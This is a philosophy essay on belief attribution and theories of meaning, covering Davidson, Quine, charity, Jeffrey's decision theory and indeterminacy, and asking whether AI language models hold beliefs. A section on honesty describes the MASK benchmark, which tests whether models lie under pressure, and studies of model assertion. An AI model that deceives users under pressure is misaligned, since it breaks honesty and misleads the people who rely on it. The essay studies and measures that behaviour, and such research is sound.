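# Belief attribution and theories of meaning: from human speakers to AI language models

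## The question and the notions it uses

Belief attribution is the practice of saying what someone believes. People attribute beliefs to each other mostly on the basis of speech, and philosophers have argued for more than half a century about how much of a speaker's language an observer must know before the speech reveals any belief. Suppose a woman standing near a river says "the bank is closed". Her belief is about a branch's opening hours if "bank" means a financial institution, and about a footpath if it means the side of the river. The observer may be certain that she is sincere, and so that she takes her sentence to be true, and still not know which belief she has. Knowing what she means by "bank" would resolve this, but the observer usually works out what she means by first assuming what she believes. If she has just looked at a barrier across the towpath, the observer assumes that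 she believes the path is shut, as anyone who saw the barrier would, and concludes that "bank" probably means the river's edge.

Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher who greatly influenced this debate, called a speaker's holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the forces are what the words mean and what the speaker believes, and an observer sees only their combined effect. Davidson's method for separating them, radical interpretation, starts with no knowledge of either. This raises the questions of whether anyone who ascribes beliefs to a language user must rely on an overall theory that interprets the user's language, and whether the user must know such a theory to understand words. Both questions now also arise for AI language models, which write fluent English, though philosophers disagree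 about whether they believe any of what they write.

### Belief, assertion and meaning

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Belief requires no reflection; people believe that they have heads without thinking about it. What a person believes is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the difference between sentences and propositions with "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", two sentences that express the same proposition. One sentence can also express two propositions, as "the bank is closed" does depending on the sense of "bank". Believing, wanting and intending are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something that can be true or false. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition, so one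 person may hope that the bank is closed while another fears that it is.

Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and on the usual account should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Lotteries challenge the view that belief is just high credence. Someone with one ticket may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower.

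Assertion is a public act that normally expresses a belief, but either can occur without the other. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adopts the usual explanation, which is that to assert something is to vouch for one's own belief in it. Someone who asserts Moore's sentence therefore vouches for a belief and then denies having it. A pupil who reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it, because reading aloud doesn't vouch for a belief. People can also hold beliefs without asserting them, as a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 had good reason to do.

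A theory of meaning, in Davidson's sense, is a finite set of statements about words and how they combine that together imply the meaning or truth condition of every sentence of a language. It does not define meaning. A fragment for German might contain one statement that "Schnee" means snow, another that an object satisfies "x ist weiss" if and only if it is white, and a rule that joins the two expressions into a sentence. Together they imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The set has to be finite because speakers learn a limited stock of words and ways of combining them, which they then use to understand an unlimited number of sentences, such as "Socrates sits" and "Socrates sits and Plato stands".

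This structure is also why the theory has to cover the whole language. An observer who decides that "bank" means only the river's edge assigns a truth condition to every sentence containing the word, including "the bank charges interest". If the woman says that next, the observer needs a second entry for "bank" and a way to tell which entry applies.

### Four theses

It is easy to run together four claims about how belief depends on language. Davidson's name attaches to all of them, with varying justice.

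The evidence thesis says that we can find out a language user's detailed beliefs only by interpreting the user's language. Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter's evidence cannot include detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so a theory must interpret the utterances and specify some of the beliefs together. The thesis is limited to detailed beliefs because behaviour alone can be evidence of simpler ones. If the woman turns back at the barrier, her behaviour is evidence that she believes the way is blocked, but not that she believes the council blocked it on Tuesday because of erosion upstream.

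The constitution thesis is the claim that the best overall interpretation of a language user determines what that user believes, and that no further fact could make this interpretation wrong. If two incompatible interpretations do equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. Davidson and Daniel Dennett both accepted this consequence.

According to the language thesis, only a creature with an interpretable language has beliefs. One of Davidson's arguments for it is that a belief has a definite content only within a rich network of other beliefs. When a squirrel runs up a tree and a dog barks up at it, we want to say that the dog believes the squirrel is in the tree, but the dog does not know that trees have roots or need water. Critics answer that an ordinary person who knows little about boron can still believe that it is a chemical element, and that a dog's dealings with trees,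 which involve scent and territory, may be as rich as that person's grasp of boron. This answer looks strong against that argument, but Davidson had others. One was that a believer must have the concept of belief, and so understand that beliefs can be false, which he thought required language.

The knowledge thesis is the claim that understanding a word consists in knowing facts about its meaning or use. This is propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is so, as opposed to knowing how to do something.

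One can accept any of the four theses and reject another. For example, a historian with letters in an undeciphered script may be sure that only deciphering them will reveal what the writer thought about the harvest. She may also be sure that the writer's beliefs were settled facts in the writer's brain, however later readers interpret the letters. She then accepts the evidence thesis and rejects the constitution thesis.

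Dennett kept the idea that interpretation fixes belief but dropped the requirement that a believer have language. In his view, a system has beliefs if we can predict it well by treating it as a rational agent. He conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would then have beliefs, such as the belief that its opponent will not sacrifice a rook for a pawn.

The language thesis does not entail the evidence thesis. Someone might agree with Davidson that only speakers have beliefs and still expect a good enough brain scan to show what a speaker believes even when the speaker says nothing. The philosopher David Lewis allowed evidence of this kind. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Lewis's interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a person, whereas Davidson's has only behaviour.

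A person can hold the knowledge thesis and reject the language thesis, and holding the first even gives some reason to reject the second. Most philosophers treat propositional knowledge as a kind of belief. If understanding a first word consists in knowing a fact about it, then a child who understands her first word must have at least one belief by then, and it is natural to suppose that she already had beliefs about the people and things around her.

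How far Davidson himself was committed to the knowledge thesis is less clear than it may seem. In *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Gross presents him as asking what knowledge would suffice for understanding another person's speech, and what evidence could in principle support that knowledge. A speaker may not have the knowledge that would suffice for an interpreter, just as a cyclist can stay upright without knowing the mechanics of balance that an engineer could write down. Gilbert Ryle, who popularized the distinction between knowing how and knowing that, would have said that much intelligent activity is like cycling in this respect, though some later philosophers have argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that.

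These disputes draw on two general views of belief. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. On this view, a system's beliefs consist only in patterns in what it does or would do. Representationalism is the view that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. On a common version, to believe that snails are hermaphrodites is to have a representation with that content in memory, available for inference and planning.

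In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an alien named Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. An interpretationist can credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines at once. A representationalist may well do the same, but would be guessing about what is in his head.

### What a language model is

Strictly speaking, a language model is a mathematical function. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan 2024) describes it as taking a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returning a probability for each possible next token. In symbols, the model computes P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), the probability of token tᵢ given the tokens before it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) gives the example of "The cat sat on the", after which the model assigns some probability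 to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". To produce text, a program selects a token with a relatively high probability, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that carries information about that token but not its neighbours, so "bank" starts out the same in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. Layer after layer, the attention mechanism then mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bank" can differ between "she paid the cheque in at the bank" and "she moored the boat at the bank".

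Activations are the temporary numbers that arise during such a run. The weights are the strengths of the connections between the network's units, and they persist from one run to the next. Chalmers matches this difference to an older philosophical distinction between standing beliefs and active judgements. A person who is asleep still has the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France. If a model had standing beliefs, they would be in the weights, while a judgement it was actively making would be in the activations.

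Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they run the network on an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, and after each prediction adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on sample prompts with good responses, and then on ratings from people or other AI systems that favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. At this stage, developers also train many recent models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

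Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. The inference overlooks post-training, which optimises the network for other things, and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, but brains also do many other things.

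Another question is which thing the beliefs would belong to. Shanahan notes that the bare function does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot, and argues that talk of belief needs fewer caveats as the systems grow more sophisticated. Agents are among the most sophisticated, joining a model to tools, databases and often a memory. An agent can look up a branch's opening hours, find that the branch closes at noon and rebook an appointment, so an observer can interpret its actions as well as its sentences.

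### Honest, deceptive or mistaken

Suppose an assistant tells a customer that the bank is open when it is closed. If the assistant believes that the bank is open, it is honest but mistaken. If it believes that the bank is closed and intends the customer to think otherwise, it is lying. If it has no beliefs, neither description fits, though its statement is still false. People can also be honest without being truthful. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who makes a wrong call because of a paranoid but sincere belief in a bribe. The referee is honest, but the call is untruthful.

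Safety research depends on such distinctions. Chalmers observes that a system which represents a war might believe that the war has broken out or might have the war as a goal, and that anyone responsible for the system needs to know which. It is not obvious that the vocabulary of belief applies to such systems, but there is some evidence that it is useful. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it predicted the model's answers to new prompts. They found the description useful for highly capable models. An interpretationist will take this as strong support for the claim that the models have beliefs, while a representationalist will want to know what is happening inside them.

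Lying also seems to require assertion, and whether models assert anything is disputed. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes Bernard Williams, who tied assertion to deciding to say something that does or does not match what one believes. On that view, a system that cannot decide or believe would not assert anything. It might still pass on information much as an asserting speaker does, if its sentences depend reliably on the information it has.

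Zheng and colleagues studied a related question, whether models understand what asserting something requires of a speaker. They gave 12 models Moore's sentences and asked whether what the speaker said made sense. Models accepted the sentences far more often when the speaker was reading half of the sentence aloud. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary coherent sentence. So the models were sensitive to the act as well as the words. But the situations in which a model would say such a sentence itself did not match those it inferred when someone else said it, and its written reasoning often applied a remembered rule about Moore's paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. If so, this is a difficulty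 for the knowledge thesis, or at least for a version that covers assertion, since a system could know the relevant fact and fail to apply it to itself.

Developers who want to measure a model's honesty have to do so before these questions are settled. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie under pressure, acknowledges that the debate about model belief continues and counts an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently. Its researchers ask a model a neutral question, check that the answer stays the same, and then ask again with a prompt that gives the model a motive to deceive. They mark the model down for honesty if the two answers differ, and for accuracy if the belief is false. To compare the answers, they first have other language models translate each one into a proposition. They therefore infer the model's beliefs by assuming they already know what its words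 mean, which the observer by the river could not assume.

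## How a speaker's beliefs and meanings are worked out together

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who taught Davidson, imagined a linguist with even less evidence than the observer by the river. She lives among people whose language no outsider has studied, and she has to translate it using only what they do and what is happening around them. Quine called this task radical translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* retells his best-known example. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a provisional translation, because she would have said that herself.

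She then looks for more evidence. Suppose she has worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no. She points to a rabbit of a different colour and asks "Gavagai?", and the man answers "Evet". She points to an owl and asks again, and he answers "York". For Quine, assents and dissents of this kind were all the evidence there could be. A sentence's "stimulus meaning", in his terms, is the set of sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it or dissent from it. "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if whatever prompts the man to assent to the first also prompts the linguist to assent to the second.

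A second linguist could translate "Gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Nobody sees a rabbit without seeing an undetached part of one, so the man's answers fit both translations, and further pointing will not help. Quine concluded that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to, rather than a fact that is hard to discover.

Davidson kept Quine's set-up but changed what the linguist produces. Quine's linguist writes a translation manual, which pairs sentences with sentences. Someone who knows neither Turkish nor Finnish could memorise a Turkish–Finnish manual and still understand nothing in either language. Davidson's interpreter instead states the conditions under which each sentence is true, and so connects the speaker's words to the world. She relates them to things like rabbits and rain, whereas Quine's linguist related them only to patterns of light on the eye.

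Neither philosopher was describing how people learn languages. Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky objected that working linguists use far more information than Davidson's interpreter has, and that children learn their first language quite differently. In *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?*, Davidson agreed with both points but denied that they counted against his account. He wanted to know what makes people's thoughts and speech intelligible to others, and thought this question would remain even if everyone were born speaking English.

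### From "Es regnet" to a theory

Davidson's own example is a man called Kurt who says "Es regnet". The interpreter moves through three statements:

1. Kurt speaks German, he holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and it is raining near him on Saturday at noon.
2. Any German speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time.
3. "Es regnet" is true when a German speaker says it at a given time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time.

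Statement 1 is evidence. Kurt may show that he holds the sentence true by asserting it honestly or by nodding when somebody else says it. The interpreter must judge that he isn't joking or reciting a poem, but she needn't know what the sentence means. She arrives at Statement 2 by generalising over speakers and times, after watching enough German speakers in different weather. Read strictly, Statement 2 is false, because Kurt won't hold the sentence true if it rains while he is asleep or in a cellar. Kirk Ludwig (2011) points out in *Donald Davidson* that such generalisations hold only under certain background conditions.

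Statement 3 is a T-sentence, a form that Davidson took from the logician Alfred Tarski. It differs from statement 2 mainly in that "is true" replaces "holds true". The interpreter's observations don't justify that change, and she can make it only by assuming that German speakers are usually right about whether it is raining. This assumption is an application of the principle of charity, on which the whole method depends.

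Because Kurt can always produce new sentences, the interpreter then looks for axioms about single words that would together imply the T-sentences she has. Ludwig gives a small theory of this kind for a fragment of French:

- "Marie" refers to Mary, and "Jean" refers to John.
- A name followed by "dort" is true if and only if what the name refers to is sleeping.
- A name, then "aime", then a second name is true if and only if what the first name refers to loves what the second refers to.
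- "Ce n'est pas le cas que" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.
- Two sentences with "et" between them are true if and only if both are true.

By the axiom for "Ce n'est pas le cas que", the sentence "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if "Jean aime Marie" is not true. By the axiom for "aime", "Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if what "Jean" refers to loves what "Marie" refers to. By the axioms for the names, "Jean" refers to John and "Marie" refers to Mary. So the whole sentence is true if and only if it is not the case that John loves Mary.

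The interpreter also tests her axioms by what they predict. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" while a garden sprinkler is hitting the window. She can attribute this to a false belief about the weather, or she can change her axiom so that "regnet" covers any falling water. The second choice affects every other sentence with "regnet" in it. It also implies that Kurt will say "Es regnet" while standing beside the sprinkler and looking at it. If he doesn't, she returns to the old axiom and attributes the false belief to him. She keeps adjusting until the theory as a whole fits the evidence as well as she can make it.

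A theory of truth may not tell anyone what sentences mean. Tarski assumed that the right-hand side of each T-sentence translates the sentence on the left. Davidson could not assume this, since translation is part of what the interpreter is trying to achieve, so he required only that the T-sentences be true. But this requirement is also met by the T-sentence that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green. Davidson answered that a theory with this consequence would be wrong about other sentences. Its axioms would have to connect "Schnee" with grass or "weiss" with green, and German speakers who point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee" would show that it was mistaken. He added that T-sentences have to hold as laws, so that they would still be true if snow were some other colour.

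In 1976 John Foster and Brian Loar independently showed that this was not enough. A theory could have an axiom for "dort" that makes "Marie dort" true if and only if Mary is sleeping and the earth moves. Every T-sentence would still be true, because the earth does move, but "Marie dort" does not mean that Mary is sleeping and the earth moves. Requiring T-sentences to be laws might exclude this example, but it won't exclude adding "and 2 + 2 = 4", which would be true whatever the world was like. Davidson then hoped that radical interpretation itself would solve the problem. He thought that a theory that best fits all the evidence about what speakers hold true would give the meanings of their sentences.

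### Why neither can come first

The interpreter needs charity because of an argument that Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, states very compactly. Its steps are these:

1. Which sentences a speaker holds true depends on what the sentences mean and on what the speaker believes.
2. An observer can know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means or which belief lies behind it.
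3. Without understanding the speaker's words, the observer cannot make fine distinctions between the speaker's beliefs.
4. Without knowing a good deal about what the speaker believes, the observer cannot tell what the words mean.
5. So the observer has to work out beliefs and meanings together, from evidence that assumes neither.

Step 1 is hard to deny if the speaker is sincere and hasn't made a slip of the tongue. Some philosophers have opposed step 4 because they explain what words mean by what speakers intend their hearers to believe, and they might hope to discover those intentions first. Davidson answered that these intentions are as finely detailed as the meanings they are supposed to explain. Someone who could already tell that the woman by the river intended her hearer to believe that the council had closed the path because of erosion would have solved the hard part of the problem.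 Step 3 is easier to reject. Lewis had no reason to grant it, because his interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a person.

The interpreter's problem is like solving one equation with two unknowns. If x + y = 10, we can work out either number only once we know the other. Hearing more sentences helps somewhat, because the same words recur in new combinations, but new sentences also express new beliefs. As Ludwig describes it, the interpreter uses charity to fix the beliefs and can then solve for the meanings.

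If the argument is sound, an observer who has only behaviour to go on cannot settle what a speaker believes before settling what the speaker's words mean, or the other way round. To get from this point about evidence to the constitution thesis, Davidson also had to claim that an interpreter's evidence includes everything that could make an interpretation correct.

### The ketch and the yawl

Davidson's best example is an ordinary conversation about boats. Ketches and yawls are sailing boats with a smaller mast behind the main mast. The smaller mast is in front of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. You are watching a ketch sail by when your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl."

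The speaker may mean by "yawl" what other people mean and have a false belief about the boat, or she may use "yawl" for ketches and have a true belief. Either interpretation explains what she said. Davidson thought that if her eyesight is good and she has a clear view, the second is more plausible, since it is easier to believe that someone has mixed up two nautical words than that she has failed to see a mast in front of her. People adjust their interpretations like this all the time, usually without noticing.

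Her next remark may change the interpretation. Suppose she adds, "I do like the little mast right at the back, behind the rudder." Now it looks as if she knows what a yawl is and has misjudged where the mast stands, perhaps because the boat was turning. She would be wrong about the mast even if she meant something else by "yawl", so the interpreter may as well keep the word's usual meaning and attribute to her one mistake that explains both remarks.

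Suppose instead she says, "You can tell by the little mast in front of the rudder." She has seen correctly where the mast is and gives its position as her reason for calling the boat a yawl, so her mistake, if it is one, is about the word. If a real yawl passes close by the next morning and she says "And there's a ketch", the case for reinterpretation is stronger. To maintain that she used both words normally, we would have to suppose that she misperceived both boats, in opposite directions, in good light. If she calls the second boat a yawl as well, a third interpretation becomes possible, on which "yawl" is her word for any two-masted boat of this kind.

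No single one of these remarks settles the matter, because the interpreter has to understand it too. Someone defending the first interpretation could suggest that she uses "in front of" to mean "behind". But that would affect how to interpret everything else she says about where things are, and if she gives good directions to the harbour café, the suggestion will quickly become absurd. An interpreter can keep any one assignment of meaning by making changes elsewhere, but then has to judge the interpretation as a whole. Davidson thought that in some cases no evidence or general principle would force a choice between a difference of belief and a difference of concept.

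### Charity and systematic error

Davidson divided charity into two principles, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls coherence and correspondence. Under coherence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs fit together logically, which gives her a way to identify the logical words. One of Davidson's examples is "It rained in Spain and we all got wet". Anyone who accepts that sentence will accept each half separately. This holds whatever sentences "and" joins, which is good evidence that "and" expresses conjunction. Someone who assents to "John is taller than Sam" will also assent to "Sam is shorter than John", but that pattern depends on the words "taller" and "shorter", so it helps the interpreter understand those words.

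Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the surroundings, especially about things they can both see. She starts by matching each sentence with conditions she believes are present when the speaker holds it true. Davidson gave more weight to agreement about general regularities than about particular cases, and more to agreement about what is in plain view than about what is hidden or has to be inferred.

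Davidson sometimes wrote as if the interpreter's aim were to make the speaker agree with them as often as possible. The encyclopedia calls this misleading, and a case of systematic error shows why. In a village where the church clock is an hour slow, a woman might say "It's noon" every day at one o'clock. An interpreter who simply maximised agreement would decide that "noon" is her word for one o'clock. A better interpreter would notice that she looks at the clock before she speaks, and conclude that she falsely believes it is noon, as anyone who trusted the clock would. Repairing the clock would test the two interpretations. If she had a false belief, she would start saying "It's noon" at twelve, but if "noon" were her word for one o'clock, she would keep saying it at one.

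Charity therefore allows a speaker to be wrong regularly and for years, as long as the interpreter can explain the error. But in this case the explanation relies on many beliefs that the woman has right, about where the church is, what clocks are for and what the position of the hands indicates. Davidson replied to the suggestion that someone might be wrong about nearly everything by arguing that error needs a background of correct beliefs like these. Your companion can be wrong about whether the boat is a yawl because she is right that it is a boat, is on the water and has two masts. Without those beliefs, it is hard to see what would make her mistaken belief a belief about that boat. Davidson wrote that until an interpreter has matched a large number of the speaker's sentences with her own, "there are no mistakes to make", and so charity is "forced on us".

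This is persuasive about what an interpreter must do. Davidson wanted the stronger conclusion that anyone who has beliefs has mostly true ones, which does not follow from the method alone. If an interpreter assigns a speaker beliefs that she herself mostly considers true, she ensures only that the two of them largely agree, and they might agree on many falsehoods. *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic* (Eelink, 2014) explains that Davidson filled this gap by claiming that a perceptual belief is about whatever typically causes the believer to have it. If rain typically causes the belief that Kurt expresses with "Es regnet", then the belief is about rain and is true on most of the occasions when he has it. Any single belief may still be false. The claim is most plausible for beliefs about things people can see and touch. It gives much less reason to think that beliefs about the causes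 of disease or the age of the earth are true, and whole communities have been wrong about these for centuries.

### Preferring one sentence true to another

In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson explained why he no longer thought it was enough for an interpreter to know which sentences a speaker holds true. She also needs to know what the speaker treats as evidence for what, and this requires knowing his degrees of belief. If Kurt becomes more confident of one sentence whenever he becomes more confident of another, this is a clue to how their meanings are related, but a record of which sentences he holds true will usually not show it. Davidson had also come to think that an observer can't tell whether a person holds a sentence true without already assuming a good deal about what the person wants. For example, someone who nods may agree with what was said or may just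 want the conversation to end.

He therefore proposed using a different kind of evidence, an agent's preference for one sentence being true rather than another. An interpreter might discover that Kurt would rather "Es schneit" were true than "Es regnet" without knowing what either sentence means. His preference depends on what the sentences mean, what he wants and how likely he thinks various outcomes are, so the interpreter now has three unknowns instead of two.

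Davidson modeled his solution on decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. There, too, what we observe, a person's choices, results from two things we don't observe, her beliefs and desires. A person who declines a bet may think she will lose or may not much want the prize. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey found a way to separate the two. Suppose a woman would rather have a horse than a bicycle, and we offer her two gambles on an event that she doesn't care about in itself. One pays the horse if the event happens and the bicycle if it doesn't, and the other reverses the prizes. If she is indifferent between the gambles, she must think the event is as likely as not. Once we have found an event to which she gives a probability of ½, we can use further gambles to measure how much she values other things, and then use those values to measure her other degrees of belief.

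Davidson couldn't use gambles, because an interpreter cannot tell that a sentence describes a gamble until she already understands much of the language. He turned to a later version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey, which does without them. Jeffrey's notion of desirability is something like the value of a piece of news, and as Schwarz notes in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, it is a weighted average. If a sentence could come true in either of two ways that exclude each other, its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by how probable each is. Writing P for probability and des for desirability, and assuming that s and t cannot both be true and that at least one of them has some probability:

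des(s or t) = [P(s) × des(s) + P(t) × des(t)] / [P(s) + P(t)]

Now let t be the negation of s. One of the two has to be true, so their probabilities add up to 1 and the bottom of the fraction disappears:

des(s or not-s) = P(s) × des(s) + P(not-s) × des(not-s)

"s or not-s" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens. Nobody can be pleased or disappointed to learn it, so Jeffrey set its desirability at 0. Since P(not-s) is 1 − P(s), this gives:

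0 = P(s) × des(s) + (1 − P(s)) × des(not-s)

Solving for P(s):

P(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not-s))

Suppose Kurt likes skiing, and "Es schneit" has a desirability of 3 for him and its negation −1. Then his credence in "Es schneit" is P(s) = 1 / (1 − 3/(−1)) = 1/4. As a check, 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0. This makes intuitive sense because he more or less expects the sentence to be false, so learning that it is false would disappoint him only a little, while learning that it is true would be a pleasant surprise.

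The formula gives a sensible answer only if either the sentence or its negation is more desirable than the tautology and the other is less desirable. With desirabilities of 3 and 1, for example, the probability would be −½, but a rational agent cannot regard both a sentence and its negation as good news. If Kurt is indifferent to both, each has a desirability of 0 and the formula gives no answer, so the interpreter has to combine the sentence with others that Kurt cares about.

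She starts with only an order of preference, not with numbers such as 3 and −1. But the order contains information about probability. Suppose Kurt ranks two sentences equally, both above the tautology, but prefers the negation of the first to the negation of the second. Then he must think the first less probable, because learning that it is false would disappoint him less. Given enough such comparisons, and some assumptions about how rich the ranking is, Jeffrey's method yields a scale for probabilities and then one for desirabilities.

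To use any of this, however, the interpreter has to know which sentence is the negation of which, and at the start she doesn't know a single word, so she has to find the connectives first. Davidson did this with one connective, the Sheffer stroke, which is written s|t and means "not both s and t". It is enough to define all the other truth-functional connectives. For instance, s|s means "not both s and s", which is "not s". The stroke is also the only connective needed to write a tautology. If a is any sentence of the form t|u, then a|(a|a) means "not both a and not-a", which cannot be false.

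The interpreter picks an expression that joins two sentences into one, written here as |, and checks whether Kurt's preferences fit the hypothesis that it is the stroke, which means "not both". If it is, then for any sentence s, he must never rank both s and s|s above a|(a|a), or both below it. Suppose the expression really means "and". Then s|s amounts to s and a|(a|a) amounts to a, so any sentence he prefers to a breaks the rule. Davidson, with help from the logician Stig Kanger, argued that if the rule holds for every choice of sentences, and the desirability of s|s varies with s, the expression can only mean "not both". The interpreter can then easily identify the other connectives. If "Es schneit nicht" always has the same place in Kurt's ranking as "Es schneit" joined to itself by the stroke, and other sentences behave in the same way, "nicht" expresses negation.

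The interpreter now has a probability and a desirability for each of Kurt's sentences, but still does not know what any ordinary sentence means. She proceeds much as before, using his credences instead of simply which sentences he holds true. She identifies the words for "all", "some" and "is identical to" from patterns of inference. If Kurt's credence in a sentence is high when the coffee is ready and low when it isn't, she tries the hypothesis that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. For words further from observation, she looks at what he counts as evidence. If reading a high number on a thermometer makes him more confident that a term applies, the term may well mean "fever".

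The theory applies strictly only to a perfect logician whose preferences never conflict. Davidson admitted that it does not account for inconsistency, so an interpreter who applies it to a real person has to add a great deal of charity. He also admitted that nobody ever has enough evidence of this kind. He compared the procedure to an informal proof that an agent's attitudes and meanings could be recovered from such evidence if the agent were as rational as the theory requires.

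### Indeterminacy

Even with complete evidence and a perfectly rational agent, the procedure leaves more than one answer, and this is already true of the desirabilities and probabilities. We can replace every desirability d in Kurt's ranking with d/(1 + 0.2d) and multiply the probability of each sentence by 1 + 0.2d. As long as no sentence had a desirability of −5 or less, all his preferences stay in the same order and Jeffrey's axiom still holds. But "Es schneit" now has a desirability of 1.875, its negation has −1.25, and Kurt's credence in snow is 0.4 instead of 0.25. Within this theory, a bet can't show which credence is right, because a sentence about accepting a bet is one more item in the ranking, and the change leaves the ranking as it was.

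Davidson welcomed this result because it matched what he expected of language. As the yawl example showed, one can change the meanings ascribed to a speaker by making compensating changes in the beliefs, just as one can change the desirabilities by adjusting the probabilities. Quine had concluded that speakers' words have no determinate meanings and that we should give up the ordinary notion of meaning. Davidson agreed that several incompatible interpretations might fit all the evidence and that none would then be uniquely correct, but he thought this harmless. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identified meaning with the structure that all the successful interpretations share.

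His usual comparison was with units of measurement. If one person says that it is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and another that it is 10 degrees Celsius, they don't disagree, because they are using different numbers to keep track of the same temperatures. In the same way, he thought, two interpreters use their own sentences in different ways to keep track of the same pattern in a speaker's behaviour. The comparison fits Kurt's credences less well, because credences of 0.25 and 0.4 are on the same scale, from 0 to 1, and it is natural to think that at most one of them is Kurt's.

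### Ludwig's objection

Ludwig argues that the comparison fails for meanings too, and that this undermines much of what Davidson wanted from radical interpretation. Ludwig says the interpreter should be looking for a theory whose T-sentences give the meanings of the speaker's sentences, which rules out T-sentences with "and the earth moves" added. Davidson tended to say instead that a theory is good enough if it passes the interpreter's tests. Ludwig points out that we then can't ask whether the tests are any good. Once the aim is clear, we can ask whether the interpreter's data would be enough to reach it.

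He thinks they would not, because the data are correlations between sentences that speakers hold true and conditions around them, and wherever there is one such correlation there are many. A speaker who holds "Gavagai" true when a rabbit is present also does so when an undetached rabbit part is present. More generally, a rabbit causes someone to hold "Gavagai" true only if other conditions are in place, such as daylight and a clear view. An interpreter could take the sentence to be about one of these conditions and treat the rabbit as part of the background. If she did this systematically, she might reach a theory that fitted the same behaviour but was very different from the usual one.

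Davidson held that meanings are public, so there are no facts about them beyond those an interpreter could discover. Theories that fit the interpreter's evidence equally well would then all capture whatever facts there are, as Fahrenheit and Celsius both do for temperature. He used this argument to resist the natural conclusion that the evidence is insufficient and something else determines what the speaker means.

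Ludwig replies that numbers can serve in this way because they have more structure than temperatures. We can freely choose which temperature gets 0, for example, because that feature of the numbers corresponds to nothing in the weather. For the comparison to work, the interpreter's language would have to be richer than the speaker's in the same way. Ludwig gives the example of a dog, Rover, who wags his tail when a car pulls into the drive. We can say that Rover thinks his master is home or that he thinks his provider is home. Either will do for keeping track of him, because nothing in his behaviour matches the distinction our language draws between the two. But a speaker who shares the interpreter's language has a language exactly as rich as his. If he can mean "rabbit" as opposed to "undetached rabbit part", so can she, yet her behaviour leaves the same choice of theories open. In her case,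 at least, these distinctions are not just features of the measuring scale.

A follower of Quine could answer that the interpreter's own words are indeterminate too. That is consistent, but we stated the problem by contrasting a theory on which "gavagai" means rabbit with one on which it means undetached rabbit part. If our own words don't distinguish rabbits from their parts, it is not clear what that contrast was.

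In later work Davidson added another person to his account. When two people respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, this can determine what their thoughts are about, namely the common cause of their responses. Ludwig doubts that this narrows down the possible objects of thought very much. When two people watch the news on television, their reactions have common causes on the screen, inside the set, in the newsroom, in a satellite and in the distant place where the events happened. The idea of a common cause does not determine which of these their thoughts are about.

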